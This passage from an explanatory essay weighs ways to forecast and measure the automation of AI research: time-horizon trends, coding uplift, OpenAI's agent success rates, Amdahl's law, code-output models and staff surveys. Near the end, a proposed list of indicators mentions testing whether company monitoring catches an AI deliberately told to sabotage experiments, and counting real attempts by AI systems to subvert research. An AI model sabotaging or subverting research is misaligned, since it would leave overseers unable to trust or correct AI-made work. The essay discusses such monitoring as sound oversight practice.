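The main argument for a value below 1 is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Their time horizon would then be infinite, so the line has to turn upwards at some point. Kwa considers this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when the upturn begins. The argument also depends on how the time horizon is defined. According to the fitted curves, Claude Opus 4.5 was more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks of any realistic length, yet its 50% time horizon was under five hours because the contractors usually failed long tasks too.

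A better argument is that later doublings may be easier because they require fewer new skills. Someone who can plan and finish a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, while going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires many. Nobody has tested models on enough long tasks to find out whether this is true.

AI help with research could also speed up progress. The simulation models that separately, through its feedback loop, so a forecaster who chooses a low $g$ because of AI assistance counts the effect twice.

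### The case for slowing down

The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, energy and recruitment as possible limits on growth. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to seven-month doublings. Companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which at first used little of their computation. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, they can't easily expand it tenfold again. Continuing to scale up total computation would cost trillions of dollars after 2030.

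The projection depends heavily on when a slowdown begins. If time horizons keep doubling every 105 days until they reach a month in early 2027, and every 7 months after that, they reach a year in spring 2029. Without the slowdown, they would reach a year about 12 months earlier.

One commenter on the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because METR's 80% time horizons seemed to return to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. Later evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. METR found that the company's progress had sped up, and The Indian Express reports that it saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress. A bottleneck could still appear. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

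### Extending the speed-up instead of the hours

The trouble with time-horizon thresholds led the AI Futures Project to look for other measures. Its favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The time until an automated coder arrives is then

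$$d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

where $U_0$ is the current uplift, $U^*$ is the uplift that stands for an automated coder and $d$ is the doubling time. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date in spring 2028.

This forecast is much less sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full simulation, adds less than four months. It is more sensitive to the starting value:

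| Current uplift | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

These starting values are all defensible. METR's study of developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was an underestimate because of who took part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April.

A commenter raised the more basic objection that no speed-up of human coders shows that AI can code without them. An engineer directing a hundred agents might work 20 times as fast and still be indispensable. Uplift is a good measure of how much AI is helping, but a forecaster who uses it to predict when an automated coder will arrive also needs evidence of AI working independently.

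The AI Futures Project also based a forecast on revenue. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the group extended that trend to the revenue it guessed such a company would have when it first had an automated coder. Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had guessed the inputs for all three methods and they used the same simulation. The group acknowledges that it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

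### The forecast of November 2026

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown in development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

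| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending researchers' self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
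| AI Futures simulation, filtered to match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group infers that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Filtering means running the simulation with many sets of parameters and keeping only the runs that reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates, because it rules out many of the runs in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

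The filtered result needs particular caution. Before the report, even the group's most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Filtering assumes that reality is following one of the simulation's rare fast runs, but a result this surprising may also mean that the simulation is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the simulation that could explain the surprise and reached no strong conclusions.

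The methods are also far from independent, because several draw on Anthropic's own figures for the same few months. If much of the company's faster progress came from a one-time improvement in training, most of the dates in the table are too early. The forecast is still worth taking seriously, because extending the recent pace without further acceleration also gives 2027.

### Forecasts from other methods

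The same group has a method that needs no capability axis. It compares real events with *AI 2027*, its own scenario from April 2025, in which full coding automation arrives at the start of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to 75%. The scenario's 1.75 years then become

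$$\frac{1.75}{0.75} \approx 2.3$$

years, which gives mid-2027. At 60% of the scenario's pace, the date would be early 2028. This avoids choosing a threshold in hours, but it assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order.

Forecasts by other people and methods cover a much wider range:

| Forecast | End point | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
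| The same survey | every occupation fully automated | 2116 |
| Ajeya Cotra's estimate from the computation needed to train a brain, 2020 | AGI | 2050 |
| Epoch's GATE model, also based on computation | AGI | 2034 |
| Metaculus and Manifold forecasts combined, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| AI companies' revenue extended, 2025 | $100 trillion a year | end of 2031 |
| METR's simple model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | about 2032 |

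Every row except the last comes from the AI Futures Project's 2025 review of forecasting methods. The survey is a poor guide to current expert opinion because it predates the first reasoning models. Its answers were also inconsistent. A machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every occupation, but the surveyed researchers' forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Forecasts also differed depending on whether researchers were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

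Forecasts based on computation have changed with their inputs. Davidson's earlier, more detailed model gave 2040 when he published it, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computation and algorithms.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is the closest comparison to the November forecast, because automating 99% of AI research is nearly the same end point as a superhuman AI researcher. Kwa built the model partly because he thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine how quickly doublings get easier, and expects direct estimates of uplift to give narrower ranges. The model treats coding and research taste as a single skill. The two forecasts differ by five years, which may be due to that simplification or to the nine months of new data. Rerunning his model with the November figures would show how much each contributes.

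## Measuring how much AI research is already automated

Forecasters who extend a trend in time horizons or test scores to predict automated AI research have to guess what horizon or score it requires. They can avoid that guess by dividing AI research into kinds of work and measuring how much of each AI already does, because the end point is then AI doing all of it. The hard part is choosing the kinds of work and deciding what counts as AI doing them.

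### Six phases of research

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks for computer research scientists are too broad to be much use here. One of them, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list, with more than 60 tasks in six phases:

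| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | code and datasets |
| Run | training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | experiments, models, deployments, other people's work |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

Epoch also rates how much current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 2, a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

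A chart could show the share of tasks rated 4 or higher over time. But the ratings are Epoch's own judgement, and a simple count gives every task the same weight. If AI did 57 of 60 tasks, the chart would show 95%, even if the other three took up half of researchers' time. The list also describes how people do research now, so a task could disappear without anyone automating it. Epoch points out, for example, that AI researchers might not need to write each other memos.

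### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind. They describe its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI models that write code, run it and use other software. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
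| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. This table combines OpenAI's own summary with figures from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
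| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Launching a run and monitoring it both belong to the "run" phase, but their success rates differ by 44 percentage points. A chart with one line per phase would hide that difference, which justifies using the longer list of tasks.

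### How OpenAI estimated success

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded on tasks with a discoverable outcome, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier could determine the outcome of 600 out of 1,000 sessions, and agents had succeeded in 300 of those. The reported success rate would be 50%, but if agents succeeded in only 100 of the other 400 sessions, the rate across all 1,000 would be 40%.

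EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) confirms that the task-length bands in the November figures are also based on estimates of human effort, whereas METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks.

The September figures also counted successes that needed human help. In the six months before that report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures counted only unaided successes, so joining the two sets into one line on a chart would be misleading.

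OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success rates since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents' success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If researchers delegate only serving code, the overall rate is 25%. If monitoring later makes up 39% of the delegated tasks, the overall rate rises to 46%, although the agents are no better. The bias can also go the other way, because people tend to move on to more difficult tasks once the easy ones work. Weighting each month's success rates by the same mix of tasks would remove most of this bias.

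### A time horizon for real research

If the two bands stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, applying METR's formula to these figures gives rough time horizons for OpenAI's agents in October of 2.2 hours at 50% and about 16 minutes at 80%. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that time horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

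Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. Some of the gap between the charts and AI's performance at work probably comes from differences in whose time is measured. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, 16 minutes of their time corresponds to between 80 minutes and 5 hours on METR's scale. Messier tasks are the most likely reason for the rest of the gap.

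Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The slower growth is a better argument against the forecasts than the gap, because a constant gap would only delay them by a fixed number of doublings. But four months of data with a changing mix of tasks isn't enough to tell whether the forecasts are wrong.

### Who has the ideas

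Success rates on delegated tasks provide little information about the work researchers don't delegate. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch's phases and found that every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category, while high-level planning was still a minimal share.

That share is based on how much text the agents produced, which is a poor measure of importance. An instruction to cancel a training run takes a few words and may matter more than thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's interviews are more informative. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.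 One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

Outside tests also find that agents are weak at directing research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents received the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars for computation. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, answered criticism by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the unspent budget and the failure to change course don't depend on the reviewers' judgment.

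In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original, The Decoder reports. So models can already supply small technical ideas, though this falls short of choosing a research programme.

### Why speeding up one part isn't enough

Suppose a project takes 40 hours, half of them coding. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours and everything else still takes 20. The project takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher works 1.78 times as fast, not eight times. In general, if $w_i$ is the share of time that each kind of work originally took and $u_i$ is how many times faster it has become, the total speed-up is

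$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/u_i}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed in this example. Once coding is eight times faster, making the other work 1.5 times faster raises the overall speedup from 1.78 times to 2.53 times.

Computing power is a second limit, because researchers who think of experiments faster still have to wait for chips to run them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough formula for the pace of AI research:

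$$\text{pace} = L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is how many times faster researchers work and $K$ is how many times more computing power they have. If computing power stays the same ($K = 1$), researchers working 1.78 times as fast make progress only 1.37 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. The exponents are uncertain, but they help explain how the same company can have an eightfold improvement in coding, researchers working nearly twice as fast and a 37% faster pace of progress.

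### Controlled trials

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work is an experiment. In early 2025 METR took tasks from experienced open-source developers' own projects and randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each one. AI slowed them down by about 20% on average, although they believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

A follow-up with newer models suggested a real speed-up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable now because some developers wouldn't take part or left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose two tasks each take 10 hours by hand, and with AI one takes 9 hours and the other takes 2. The true uplift is about 1.8. If the developer leaves the second task out of the study because doing it by hand would be tedious, the measured uplift is about 1.1.

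Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of speed. If three tasks take 2 hours each by hand, and agents do them in parallel in 3 hours each, the developer finishes in 3 hours instead of 6. The work is done twice as fast, but the recorded time per task is 3 hours with AI and 2 without. METR is therefore trying other methods, including automated analysis of records of what coding agents did.

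### Counting code and agent hours

Companies can count output without running an experiment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that code per active contributor at OpenAI has risen several-fold since before 2025, and that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI's computing power also grew over that period, so better agents can't explain all of the extra experiments.

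Some popular figures measure inputs. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, even if the agent spends it on an approach that fails. The ratio therefore doesn't mean three additional researchers for every person, although it may sound that way, as Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, or about two agents running around the clock. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Rising use shows that researchers find agents worth running, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

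METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to convert a count of code into uplift. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa treats research output as

$$Y = C^{a}N^{1-a}$$

where $C$ is the amount of code, $N$ is the amount of other work, and $a$ is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With $a$ at one half and $N$ unchanged, eight times the code gives $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83 times the research.

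This is more than the 1.78 above because Kwa starts from eight times as much code, while the Amdahl's law calculation starts from coding that is eight times *faster*. That calculation assumes that each project needs the same amount of code as before, so total code output also rises only 1.78 times. In Kwa's case, researchers can use the extra code for more tests or better tools, though each further addition helps less.

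He then varied how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $u$ is the speed-up per hour of coding and $U$ is the overall uplift, his model gives

$$U = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}u^{\sigma-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad 8 = u^{\sigma}\,U^{1-\sigma}$$

Solving these for three values of $\sigma$ gives nearly the same uplift each time (at $\sigma = 1$ the model reduces to the simpler formula):

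| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. Producing eight times as much code in the little time they still spend coding requires a very large speed-up, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding and need a smaller speed-up per hour. These two effects nearly cancel.

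The result is much less robust to doubts about how useful the code is. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If we take a middle value of 1.83, eight times the lines is 4.4 times the useful code, and the uplift drops to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value. That leaves about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is best for the research because it has become more fun.

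Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level. This answers the wordiness objection well, but it doesn't address low-value code, which becomes more tempting to write as code gets easier to produce. But his calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help with any other work, which makes the result too low. His best guess is an uplift of about 2.5.

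Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and Rush's figures would make it 1.3 times as fast. In one of its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumed progress was 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, so estimates for that spring range from a small speed-up to a large one.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are the easiest way to estimate uplift, and they produce the highest figures. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude. By October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

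METR considers the twelvefold figure very weak evidence. It came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, according to Infobae. An individual's gain also differs from a company-wide speed-up.

Greenblatt's formula provides a rough check. If every researcher worked 12 times as fast with the same computing power, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast, but Anthropic's index has risen only 1.9 times as fast as before. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because not everyone used the strongest model and its help in October would show up mainly in later models. Still, developers in METR's first trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, so the polls are a poor basis for deciding how high to place a point on a chart. A rise from one poll to the next is more useful if the questions and respondents stay the same.

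People may answer more carefully when asked about trade-offs than when asked to estimate a multiplier. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents would do as much as the whole team without agents, the agents multiply each person's contribution by $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. This multiplier is far below 12, although the question was hypothetical.

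Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey. Even if ten randomly chosen people all say no, the share of all staff who would say yes could be as high as 26%.

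METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it, which a survey about full automation would miss.

### Indicators that companies could publish

No single figure so far is good enough alone, which is the starting point of Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They propose 14 indicators. These ten bear on how much research AI does:

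| Indicator | Sign of more automation | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skills | higher scores | companies commonly publish results, mostly for software engineering |
| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI alone does best | a few studies |
| Computation needed for a fixed test score | falls faster | outside estimates |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | larger reported gains | occasional surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI |
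| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | a larger part | partial evidence from OpenAI's interviews |
| How researchers spend their time | less time on automated work | OpenAI's changes in effort for some research areas |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | fewer researchers | outsiders can estimate headcount |
| How companies use their computing power | more goes to running AI internally | outside estimates and OpenAI's figures on agent use |
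| Computation's share of research spending | rises | companies would have to calculate and report it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | more of them | companies would have to collect the rules from each team |

The other four concern human oversight of AI research. Companies would test whether their monitoring catches an AI system that researchers have told to sabotage experiments. They would also measure models' tendency to misbehave, and several companies already publish results on this. Finally, they would track defects in AI-made research and count real attempts by AI systems to subvert it, which first requires agreeing on what qualifies as an attempt.

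Most of these indicators can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on computation and $2 billion on staff, so computation is 83% of the total. If it doubles its spending on computation to train a larger model, the share rises to 91% even if AI does none of the research. Headcount could also fall because of a funding problem. Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together, and suggest that companies report the commercially sensitive ones confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

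A regular record of how researchers spend their time would be the most valuable addition for estimating uplift. It would supply the shares of time needed to apply Amdahl's law, and the time Anthropic's staff now spend coding would show which row of Kwa's table is closest. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting this record with automatic time-tracking software, and recommend that third parties such as non-profit research organisations create it. Companies that used the software would have to address researchers' privacy concerns.
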